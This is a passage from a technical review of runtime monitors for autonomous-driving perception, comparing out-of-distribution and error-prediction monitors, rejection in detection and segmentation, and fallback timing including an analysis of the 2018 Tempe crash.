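The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. The network that is right on 93.7% of familiar images gets the other 6.3% wrong, along with every image from a new category. If familiar and new images are equally common, a perfect detector of new categories misses about 6% of the errors. If only one image in 100 comes from a new category, which is probably closer to ordinary driving, it misses about 86%, because most of the errors are then on familiar images. The argument is therefore stronger than it appears from the published figure.

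Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and ranked them differently for detecting errors and for detecting unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box detected the largest share of errors but did not lead in detecting unfamiliar images. They raised its share of errors detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false rejections, by leaving out the training images that the network misclassified.

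Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can make sense even when the model would have classified them correctly. Developers can measure error rates only in situations for which they have labelled images. If nobody has tested a kind of scene, its error rate is unknown and a correct answer may be luck, so a manufacturer could reasonably decide that the car should not act on that answer.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

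Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector. Their dataset, LARD, has 12,212 synthetic training images from Google Earth Studio, but they kept only the 64% that lay inside the ODD they had defined. They trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that didn't match the true one. Two boxes matched if the area they shared was at least 70% of the area they covered together.

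The ODD monitor first checked the landing limits, then the out-of-distribution monitor checked the four image properties, and then the out-of-model-scope monitor applied a version of Outside-the-Box to the values behind each detected box. Dario and colleagues report the shares of all images that were rejected errors ("safety gain"), accepted errors ("residual hazard", the same as the remaining error rate), and correct results that were rejected ("availability cost"). The last column is calculated from their figures.

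| Monitors | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

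Together, the three monitors removed almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 40.8% of all images. Selective risk fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error, compared with 9.7 for the monitors. Dario and colleagues take the way the gains add up as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but gains from random rejections would also nearly add up if the monitors rejected mostly different images.

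The out-of-model-scope monitor provided most of the useful information. About 38% of its rejections caught detector errors. The rates for the ODD monitor (22%) and the out-of-distribution monitor (21%) were barely above the 20.2% that random rejection would give. This isn't a serious criticism of the ODD monitor, because its purpose is to keep the system within the conditions it was designed for, and the designers make no claim about the detector's correctness outside them.

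The out-of-distribution monitor had its best results in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues corrupted the test images with three levels of brightness, fog, noise or one of two kinds of blur. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images, and the monitor removed all of these errors by rejecting every image. But it also rejected 99.8% of the images with the weakest noise, on which the detector was still right more than two thirds of the time. In medium fog it rejected 79% of the images, although the detector's error rate had risen only to 26.1%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare, but it would be a serious drawback for a car whose ODD includes fog.

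Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about as many as without blur. Presumably this blur left the four properties mostly within their usual ranges.

The out-of-model-scope monitor did badly on corrupted images. With the strongest noise, it removed only 4.7 percentage points of the 81.6% error. A likely reason is that it uses the values behind detected boxes, and there are no boxes when noise prevents the detector from finding the runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

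### Uncertainty as a warning of a new domain

A monitor based on the model can also stand in for an ODD monitor. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, propose this for cars, because nobody can list every change of weather, light and scenery when defining an ODD. Vogt and Buehler work at the car supplier ZF, and Schutera at ZF and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They apply Monte Carlo dropout to a finished segmentation network and count how often each category wins at each pixel. If category $i$ wins $v_i$ of $n$ runs at a pixel, the uncertainty there is

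$$u = 1 - \frac{e^{\max_i v_i / n}}{\sum_{i:\, v_i > 0} e^{v_i / n}}$$

When all five runs agree, $u$ is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.35, and a three-to-two split gives 0.45. The score for the whole image is the average of $u$ over all pixels. Vogt and colleagues suggest several thresholds on this score, at which the vehicle would first issue a notification, then slow down, and finally move to a safe state.

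Vogt and colleagues trained one version of the network only on daytime images and another only on clear-weather images, using the public driving dataset BDD10K. They then measured the rank correlation between the score and each image's true error, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. For the daytime version, the correlation was 0.77 at night and 0.68 at dawn, compared with 0.68 on daytime images. For the clear-weather version, it was 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow, compared with 0.74 on clear images. It is encouraging that the score ranked images about as well in conditions missing from the training data, but these results don't show how many bad images a threshold would reject or how many good ones it would reject with them. Vogt and colleagues also infer from correlations below 1 that the score tends to underestimate the error. This doesn't follow, because a rank correlation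 doesn't measure whether the scores are too high or too low.

To save computation, they also ran the network once per frame and treated the results from consecutive frames as repeated runs of one image. At 30 frames per second, the average uncertainty over three frames was 0.033, compared with 0.022 for three runs of a single frame. It rose to 0.065 over nine frames, and to as much as 0.118 at lower frame rates, because the scene had changed. A threshold chosen for slow traffic might therefore cause many false rejections at motorway speed.

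### Voting between perception pipelines

Comparing the outputs of several networks can provide a check that doesn't depend on the internal values of any one network. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe a car with several perception pipelines that use different sensors and networks. Each pipeline lists the objects it detects, with their categories, positions and sizes. A "function monitor" computes a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions, and ignores everything outside that zone. A majority of the pipelines must confirm each object inside the zone. If the lists differ by more than the limits set in a hazard analysis, the system excludes the inconsistent pipeline before merging the results.

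An "anomaly monitor" uses autoencoders or similar networks to check the camera image for unfamiliar content. When it finds some, the design calls for switching to a simpler pipeline without machine learning. This pipeline groups lidar points and classifies each cluster by fixed rules about size and shape. The car also records the scene for later training.

Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera network labelled the poster a truck, the lidar network did not classify it as a vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop once the poster entered the safe zone. The test covered only the comparison between pipelines, because a majority vote needs more than two.

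To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down on the ground in front of the car. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After retraining with the recorded scene, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor no longer flagged the person or triggered a stop. The planner then has to brake for the pedestrian, so retraining is an improvement only if the planner does this reliably.

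These tests show that the monitors can work in a real car. Aslam and colleagues call the tests qualitative and give no error or rejection rates, so it is unclear how often the car would stop for shadows or puddles. They also have not yet validated the automatic switch to the lidar rules.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

Voting detects a wrong label only if another pipeline produces a different one. Using both camera and lidar networks helps because a picture of a car may fool the camera network but lacks the shape that lidar measures. However, if developers trained both networks on recordings from the same drives, both may lack examples of the same rare objects, and voting cannot detect an object that both miss.

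The problem is worse when a monitor reuses the model's own features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. The features that lead the classifier to call a dog a cat also lead the monitor to accept the image as an ordinary cat. Monitoring the logits instead doesn't help, because the network computes them from the same features.

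Li and colleagues estimated how much of this problem a better score could fix. They trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor has, and measured the remaining error. Even with the largest network they tested, the error was above 5% on images of new categories that resembled familiar ones. Existing scores did worse, partly because they also include features that don't help tell the two kinds of image apart. Choosing the right features requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one set made detection worse on others.

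Using more networks and more data does not reliably solve the problem. The networks in an ensemble agree more as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar objects still occur. Adding an "anything else" category works only for things that resemble its examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither category, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice.

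Li and colleagues criticise out-of-distribution detection, as do Guérin and colleagues, but the two groups would judge some rejections differently. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a score flags a familiar image for containing objects from several categories, whereas Guérin and colleagues would welcome that rejection if the model's label was wrong. Both groups would count the dog labelled as a cat as a failure, and a more dangerous one, because neither the label nor the monitor gives any warning.

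A separately trained monitor does not share the main model's features, though it may share its training data. It is also a second learned component that needs its own evidence. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves out neural out-of-distribution detectors because such a detector would itself require another operational design domain (ODD).

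The lidar rules in the Connected Dependability Cage need no training data, but they depend on their designers' assumptions about what objects look like. They represent vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as cylinders of limited size. A person lying on the road, as in the case the anomaly monitor flagged in the car park, may not fit the cylinder.

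## Why rejection is harder in object detection and segmentation

An image classifier always produces one output, and the system only has to decide whether to use it. An object detector also has to decide how many outputs there are. A typical detector proposes many candidate boxes, gives each a probability for every category and for "background", and passes on only the boxes that score above a threshold. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, for example, discards stop sign detections that score below 0.20. Detectors therefore reject outputs on every frame, although few people call this abstention.

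### A deleted box looks like an empty road

Zoppi and colleagues justify rejection by arguing that it turns a silent error into an omission that the rest of the vehicle can detect. Deleting a bounding box doesn't do this, because the planner receives a shorter list of objects, the same list it would get if the detector had found nothing there.

Chow's rule doesn't fit either, because it gives every rejection the same cost. Deleting a box costs nothing if the box was a reflection, but it may cost a life if the box was a pedestrian. Let $p$ be the probability that the box contains a real road user, $m$ the cost of missing one, and $b$ the cost of braking for nothing. Deletion is the better choice only if $p\,m < (1-p)\,b$, or

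$$p < \frac{b}{b+m}$$

Greater caution makes a detector delete fewer boxes, even though it makes a classifier reject more labels. If a miss is 50 times as bad as needless braking, the detector should keep every box with more than a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of being real. For a classifier, the same ratio meant rejecting every label with more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

Detectors produce many low-confidence boxes from shadows and reflections, and a car that braked for every one would be unusable. Designers therefore need an option other than deleting such a box or accepting its label.

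### Alternatives to deletion

Suppose a detector draws a box around something at the roadside and gives it probabilities of 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.15 for background. With a threshold of 0.5 per category, the system deletes the box, despite an 85% chance that somebody is there.

Keeping the most probable label is also risky. Suppose the object is 4 metres from the car's path and the car will pass in two seconds. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres and can't reach the path, but a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres and can. A planner that receives the label "pedestrian" will drive on, even though there is a 40% chance that the object is a cyclist.

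The system could keep the box as an obstacle of unknown category, but the planner must then avoid the object without information about how it might move. If the planner treats the object as stationary, the vehicle passes at full speed and is no safer than with the label "pedestrian". If the planner treats the object as able to move like a cyclist, the vehicle slows down, although no cyclist is present in 60% of such cases.

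Treating unknown objects as obstacles can also leave a car too little room to drive. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at a crossroads in the CARLA driving simulator, using two objects that the car's detector had not learned: a doghouse and a moving Cybertruck. When the planner had only the onboard detector and treated both as obstacles, it failed near the turn every time. The system also has to notice that an object is unknown. Chen and colleagues marked every detection with a score below 0.8 as potentially unknown, which caught 61% of the objects from new categories in their test images. They had already removed partly hidden objects from those images, so the rate would probably be lower on a real street.

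A coarser label keeps more information. In the example, "person on foot or on a bicycle" has a probability of 0.85 and easily passes the threshold. The planner needs rules for the combined category that allow for its fastest member, so the car slows down here too. But the car can also leave the extra room it would give a person but not a cardboard box. A coarser label is less useful when the doubt is between a pedestrian and a plastic bag, because the only category that covers both is "object".

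If the planner receives all three probabilities, it can weigh the outcomes itself. Suppose a cyclist in this position has a 5% chance of riding into the car's path, and a collision is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down. Driving on has an expected harm of $0.40 \times 0.05 \times 1000 = 20$, compared with 1 for slowing down, so the car slows. It would do the same for any cyclist probability above 2%. This policy requires the most work from the planner, which has to evaluate several versions of the scene in a fraction of a second. It also depends on probabilities that match real frequencies, which softmax outputs often don't. If an overconfident detector gave the cyclist a probability of 1%, the car would pass at full speed.

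Sometimes the doubt is about an object's position. Chen and colleagues use a detector that predicts a standard deviation for each box's position and size, and their planner enlarges the box by a margin $r$ on every side. They choose $r$ so that

$$P(\max(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|) \le r) = \eta$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the errors in horizontal position and $\eta$ is the required level of safety. With a standard deviation of half a metre in both directions and $\eta$ at 95%, the margin is about 1.1 metres. The planner needs no new rules for this, only free space. Beside a car parked along the edge of a 3.5-metre lane, a 1.1-metre margin leaves 2.4 metres, enough for most cars to pass. If the standard deviation doubles, so does the margin, and the lane is closed.

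The margins also depend on how well the predicted uncertainty tracks the actual error. On KITTI, Chen and colleagues measured the error in overlap between each predicted box and the true one, seen from above, where 0 is a perfect match. The average error rose from 0.129 for the boxes with the lowest predicted uncertainty to 0.488 for those with the highest. But across individual boxes, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was only 0.54, so some badly placed boxes will get small margins.

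Waiting for more frames often works, because objects look larger and clearer as the car approaches, but the car may get too close to stop in time. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes a simulated approach at 30 mph to a stop sign partly hidden behind a parked ambulance. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop, but the average confidence of five networks did not pass the required 0.75 until the car was 13.55 metres from the sign. On a rainy night, average confidence reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres, then fell to 0.55 three metres later before rising above the threshold. A rule for waiting therefore needs a deadline, after which the planner acts as if the doubtful object were real.

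### Objects that never had a box

None of these policies helps with a person the detector missed, because there is no box to keep or enlarge. Several recent monitors are designed to predict whether a detector has missed something, based on its internal values.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for CenterPoint, which detects objects in lidar data. The monitor summarises two of the detector's internal layers with statistics such as the average and maximum of each feature. A small network then analyses these statistics over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. A frame counts as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

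On the public driving dataset nuScenes, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used single frames. This is a weak signal. When the monitor is set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also flags 75.9% of the frames without one. Only 918 of the 6,019 test frames contained a miss, so at that setting it would flag about 4,700 frames, and fewer than one in five of those would contain a miss. Even if it were set to catch only 80% of the frames with a miss, it would flag more than half of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to other evidence.

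The detector's own confidence, measured as the highest score in the frame, did worse than guessing at identifying frames with errors, with an AUROC of 0.436. The paper suggests that frames with errors tend to contain more objects. A busy street has more people for the detector to miss, but also more chances of one very confident detection.

The figures for camera images are better. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a monitor that combines features from four layers of a detector's network and learns how much weight to give each layer. With two different detectors, its AUROC was 0.84 and 0.91 on KITTI, and 0.72 and 0.80 on the larger and more varied BDD100K. At the thresholds used in the paper, the monitor failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the frames with a missed object. A high AUROC doesn't ensure a low miss rate, because the miss rate also depends on the threshold. The 21% came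 from the test with the highest AUROC, 0.91, and on the same images an older monitor that used only the last layer failed to flag 6%.

Keser and Knoll don't report how often the monitor flags frames in which the detector missed nothing. They attribute some false alarms to vehicles and bicycles that the annotators forgot to label, and suggest that the monitor can find such missing labels. But in their examples the detector had found these objects, so the alarms were still false.

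Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, add a second source of information, a general-purpose vision network called DINO. Their monitor converts DINO's features and the detector's features into two short lists of numbers. It learns to make the lists similar when the detector has found every person and different when it has missed someone. The monitor's threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of those in the accepted images. Three out-of-distribution monitors raised the share to 65.5% at most. Those monitors were not trained on examples of missed people, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the result fits the finding of Guérin and colleagues that unfamiliarity is a poor proxy for error.

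The gain was much smaller on unusual images. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over these conditions and five artistic styles, such as cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion that the monitor achieves 85% on novel images too, which contradicts their results.

They also don't report what share of the images the monitor rejected, and their measure excludes everyone in those images. The more people an image contains, the more likely the detector is to miss at least one, so the monitor probably rejects many crowded scenes, which a car would still have to handle.

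All three monitors produce one alarm per frame and don't locate the missing object. A planner can respond by slowing down, but it can't steer around the object without its location.

Comparing sensors can show where a missed object is, since a lidar may detect a person whom the camera network missed. Aslam and colleagues relied on this kind of disagreement in their poster test but reported no error rates. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that extra sensors just for monitoring are not always worth their cost. It may also be unclear which sensor is right, since lidar points without a matching camera box could come from a child or from spray behind a lorry.

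Consistency over time helps with objects the detector has already seen, because a tracker keeps them in the scene description for a while after the detector loses them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so whatever caused one miss is usually still there in the next frame. This makes nine misses in a row, which would be extremely rare if every frame were an independent trial, more likely. A version of the monitor in *TRIM* predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it identified current ones, and Yatbaz and colleagues mention persistent errors as a possible reason. A tracker can't help with a child who steps out from behind a parked van, because it has no earlier detection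 to keep.

### Rejecting pixels

A semantic segmentation system can reject parts of an image and keep the rest. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2023) with three networks, PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes recorded mostly in German cities. For each pixel, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's outputs for 19 categories and the usual outputs for correctly labelled pixels of the predicted category. They rejected pixels with a large distance.

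They define risk as 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU). For one category, this is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels that the network correctly assigned to the category, $FP$ those it wrongly assigned to it, and $FN$ those it wrongly assigned to something else. As an example of a safety requirement, they asked for a risk of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels accepted. The table gives each network's risk before rejection, calculated from the published IoU, and the share of pixels left once rejection had reduced the risk to 15%.

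| Test images | PSPNet: risk | PSPNet: pixels left | DeepLab (MobileNet): risk | DeepLab (MobileNet): pixels left | DeepLab (ResNet): risk | DeepLab (ResNet): pixels left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 17.5% | 99.19% | 20.0% | 98.18% | 19.1% | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 | 27.2% | 86.19% | 29.1% | 46.36% | 25.3% | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 40.6% | 0.27% | 47.2% | 0.01% | 31.2% | 42.66% |
| BDD100K, USA | 53.1% | 0.08% | 52.4% | 0.06% | 42.6% | 0.61% |
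| BDD100K, Israel | 54.9% | 0.16% | 58.0% | 0.01% | 42.7% | 0.07% |

On new images from Cityscapes, rejecting less than 2% of the pixels was enough to stay within the allowed risk. On KITTI-360, recorded in Karlsruhe, the networks had to reject between 7% and 54% of the pixels, although all three had performed almost equally well on Cityscapes. On BDD100K, almost no pixels were left after rejection, and even the best network would have needed an allowed risk of 28.59% to keep half of them. Geography only partly explains these differences, since A2D2 also comes from Germany. Henriksson and colleagues note that A2D2's categories are finer and that some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead.

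A real car would get worse results than those in the table, because the threshold was varied separately for each image, within that image's own range of distances. The paper describes this as infeasible in operation and as a way of showing the method's best performance. On several datasets, PSPNet's risk rose as the threshold became stricter, which means the method was removing a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones.

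Henriksson and colleagues don't break down which pixels were lost. They were probably at the edges of objects, where two categories meet, and in small or distant objects, which consist largely of edges. Readers can infer very little about this from the share of pixels left. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so the 0.81% that PSPNet lost is about 17,000 pixels. A distant pedestrian might measure 30 by 80 pixels, or 2,400, so the lost pixels could form a thin line around every building or cover seven whole pedestrians.

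Henriksson and colleagues compute risk from the accepted pixels alone, so if the system rejects every pixel of a pedestrian, that pedestrian doesn't affect the calculated risk.

Rejected pixels have one advantage over deleted boxes because they leave a gap in a known place. A planner can ignore the loss of half the sky but treat 2,400 rejected pixels in the lane ahead as a possible obstacle, which could justify slowing down. A useful measure of coverage would therefore weight pixels by location, which requires knowing the car's planned path.

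### Uncertainty that would change the plan

Some researchers already consider only the area ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* counts a missed object as hazardous only inside a region of interest, and the corridor in *TRIM* serves a similar purpose. Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty matters only if resolving it would change the driving decision. If the roadside object in the earlier example were 15 metres from the car's path, neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist could reach the path in two seconds, so the system would not need to distinguish between them. At 4 metres, whether the car has to slow down depends on which one it is.

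They apply this idea to a car that can consult a large vision-language model in the cloud, which is too slow to use on every frame. The planner first computes the cost $J$ of its best trajectory for a cautious version of the scene, $C_{\text{base}}$. It then samples other plausible positions $\xi$ for the detected objects, plans again for each, and averages the relative saving:

$$\text{EPG} = E_{\xi}\left[\frac{J(C_{\text{base}}) - J(C(\xi))}{J(C_{\text{base}})}\right]$$

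They call this the expected planning gain (EPG). If every sample leads to nearly the same trajectory, the gain is close to zero and the car doesn't send a query. It sends one when the gain outweighs the query's cost and delay and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

In CARLA, on a route of about 110 metres with four unknown objects, the car consulted the cloud twice, compared with four times for a car that asked every five seconds. It also finished sooner, averaging 22.35 seconds against 24.09. In a second set of tests, with two unknown objects, its success rate was more than 6% higher. With one unknown object, the car that asked at fixed intervals was slightly faster. All the driving tests were simulations, and the method assumes that the cloud model's answer is reliable if it arrives in time.

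The principle is convincing, but the formula captures only part of it. Suppose an object has two equally likely positions, one that would make the trip 20% better than the cautious plan and one that would make it 20% worse. The average gain is zero, so the car doesn't query the object's position, even though the answer would determine what it should do. Starting from a cautious scene makes such cases less common, but it also makes the gain mostly a measure of how much time the car could save by being less careful. A safety monitor needs to measure how much danger the car would be in if its current estimate of the scene were too optimistic.

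The samples also vary only the positions of objects the detector found. A pedestrian it missed appears in none of them and adds nothing to the expected gain, however close the pedestrian is to the car's path.

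## What the vehicle does after a rejection

When the system rejects an output, the car is still moving, so every fallback has a deadline. If a doubtful object is $d$ metres ahead, the car's speed is $v$ and its brakes can slow it at a rate $a$, the time left before it must start braking is

$$t = \frac{d}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that can brake at 7 m/s² has 1.9 seconds before it must start braking to stop short of an object 40 metres ahead. If the object is 100 metres ahead, it has 6.2 seconds. The fallbacks range from checking another sensor, which passengers never notice, to ending the trip. Fallbacks that involve a human usually take longer than 1.9 seconds.

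### Another sensor or another frame

The fastest fallback is to use information the car already has. A lidar that scans ten times a second supplies a measurement at most 0.1 seconds old. Running another network takes longer. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a simulation study of a system that supervises finished driving models, the separate object detector took a median of 0.3 seconds per run on shared research hardware. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. If the camera can't read a speed limit sign, a digital map can supply the limit at once, but that limit may be wrong if roadworks began after the map was made.

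*AutoAgent0* suggests that better information can improve both safety and route completion. Its verifier checks each planned path against the detected objects, and the car brakes if no path passes. On 200 simulated routes with rare situations, this cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of routes completed successfully also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. Correcting the list of objects, for example by comparing camera and lidar data, reduced collisions further to 0.050 and raised the success rate to 74.0%. The corrections added objects the detector had missed and removed some that didn't exist, which also reduced unnecessary braking. Part of the gain may come from extra detector modules trained on data from the same simulator, which would not help on real streets.

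Waiting for another frame takes 0.1 seconds at ten frames a second. It gives a clearer view of the object and can also suppress false alarms.

A monitor that falsely rejects 1% of frames at ten frames a second makes 360 false rejections an hour, or one every ten seconds, which is too often for the car to brake each time. If the fallback starts only after three rejections in a row, and errors are independent between frames, the probability of three false rejections in a row is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. That is about one false alarm in 28 hours. Waiting for the two extra frames delays the fallback by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

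But consecutive frames are too similar to be independent. Suppose the monitor still falsely rejects 1% of frames, but each false rejection has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false rejections an hour then come in 72 runs averaging five frames each. Of these runs, 64% last at least three frames, so there are 46 false alarms an hour, or one every 78 seconds.

Requiring three rejections in a row also delays genuine alarms, often by more than 0.2 seconds. Suppose the detector is wrong about a pedestrian in every frame and the monitor independently rejects each frame with a probability of 70%. A fallback that needs one rejection starts after 1.4 frames on average, while a fallback that needs three in a row starts after 6.4. The car covers 7 metres in the half second that the five extra frames take. If the monitor rejects only half of the frames, the average wait for three in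 a row is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds.

In a simulation in *AutoAgent0*, a car hit a pedestrian in its lane because an uncertainty warning didn't last long enough to make the car slow down. *AutoAgent0* tested the uncertainty monitor, for comparison with its own system, on a driving model that scores many candidate paths. The monitor's warning level rises when no path clearly scores best, and the car slows down after the level stays above a threshold for three consecutive updates, which takes about 0.15 seconds at 20 updates a second. Two other methods, which checked distances and predicted collisions instead of the model's uncertainty, avoided the pedestrian. This single example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often the three-update rule suppresses a warning that mattered.

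### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then changed her classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's lane. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the system to then hold back hard braking for one second, because false alarms had caused unnecessary emergency manoeuvres.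 The car began to slow down 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

The deliberate one-second delay made the crash worse, but the system had already lost more time to its changing classifications. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it needed 27 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². When the system recognised the danger, the car was about 23 metres from the woman. If it had braked immediately, it would still have hit her, but at roughly 25 km/h instead of more than 60. If the system had recognised her as a road user crossing its path 2.5 seconds before the impact, the car would have had almost 50 metres, enough to stop.

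Rejecting uncertain labels would not have been enough to prevent this. The system already had a category for unknown objects, but it was dangerous because the planner treated those objects as stationary. If an object's label changes several times in a few seconds, that is good evidence that the car should slow down, whatever the current label is.

### Waiting with a rule for the end

Deferring a decision can help if the car has a rule for what to do when time runs out. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) tested this on a different kind of input, simulated radio reports between cars about accidents or flooded roads. Some of the cars send deliberately false reports. Each receiving car weights the reports by how trusted the sender is, how close the sender was to the event and how recent the report is. It then computes the strength of the evidence for and against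 the hazard being real.

If the two values differ by at least 0.10, the car decides. Otherwise it waits and computes them again every second until it is 250 metres from the event, where it can observe the event directly. The decision zone starts at 325 metres, so a car driving straight towards the event at 50 km/h has a little over five seconds to decide.

The table compares three rules for cars that were still undecided at the end with TCEMD, an older system that always decides. Missed hazards are given as a percentage of encounters with a real hazard, and needless detours as a percentage of encounters without one.

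| Rule for undecided cars | Missed hazards | Needless detours |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the route | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Follow the stronger side | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Take the detour | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| TCEMD (always decides) | 13.5% | 13.3% |

If undecided cars kept their route, the abstaining system missed slightly more hazards than TCEMD. Its remaining error rate was still about half TCEMD's (5.1% against 10.6%), because that measure doesn't count an undecided car as an error, even if it drives into a flood. With either of the other rules, the system did better than TCEMD on both measures in the table.

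Abasıkeleş-Turgut also compared the abstaining system with a version that combined reports in the same way but decided as soon as the first one arrived. Waiting and then following the stronger side reduced missed hazards from 10.6% to 9.5% and needless detours from 9.7% to 8.0%. This is the study's best argument for abstention, because changing the threshold usually reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Waiting reduced both because more reports arrived in the meantime.

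The best rule depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than an extra detour. Sending every undecided car on the detour avoids 1.2 missed hazards per 100 real reports but causes 4.3 extra detours per 100 false ones. If real and false reports are equally common, this is worthwhile when a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a detour, which is surely true of a flooded road. The simulation assumed perfect radio reception, and its cars could wait several seconds for more reports because they were still at least 250 metres from the event. A car that has just seen a child between two parked vans has no time to wait and no extra reports to use.

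### Slowing down

A car can also use the waiting time to slow down. Reducing speed gently from 50 to 30 km/h, at 2.5 m/s², takes 2.2 seconds and 25 metres. If the doubtful object was 40 metres ahead, it is now 15 metres ahead, but the car needs only 5 metres to stop if it brakes hard, so it can continue at 30 km/h for another 1.2 seconds first. Slowing down therefore extends the time for a decision from 1.9 to about 3.5 seconds.

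Braking creates a new hazard from the traffic behind. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, with the follower one second (14 metres) behind. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car travels 21 metres. If the front car brakes at 7 m/s² and the follower then brakes equally hard, the follower hits it. If the front car slows at only 2.5 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 4 metres before the follower, braking at 7 m/s², matches its speed. A false alarm can therefore cause a crash if the car brakes hard, but is mostly a nuisance if it slows gently.

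Even gentle slowing can be harmful if it happens too often or lasts too long. The uncertainty monitor in *AutoAgent0* slowed the car at 2.5 m/s² and requested a full stop if the warning continued for ten updates. It lowered the success rate on 160 simulated routes from 63.8% to 46.3%, although the driving score, which gives partial credit for unfinished routes, rose slightly from 66.7 to 67.6. A route counted as a failure if the car collided with something, broke a traffic rule or ran out of time, so the figures don't show how many of the additional failures were dangerous rather than only slow. Each route was run only once, but a drop of 17.5 percentage points is too large to dismiss as chance.

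### Asking a human

A remote assistant can look at the camera images and confirm what the car sees or suggest a way around an obstacle. This takes time, because the car has to send the images and a person has to become available and understand the scene. An automated assistant is also slow. *AutoAgent0* sends requests for help to a large vision-language model, which took a median of 4.2 seconds to answer, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 58 metres. The simulator was paused during these requests, and *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its safety results therefore don't show protection during a real delay of that length.

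Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most collisions, so a car should be stopped or nearly stopped before it relies on a remote answer. Remote assistance can then get the car moving again. Its particular hazard is that many cars may need help at once.

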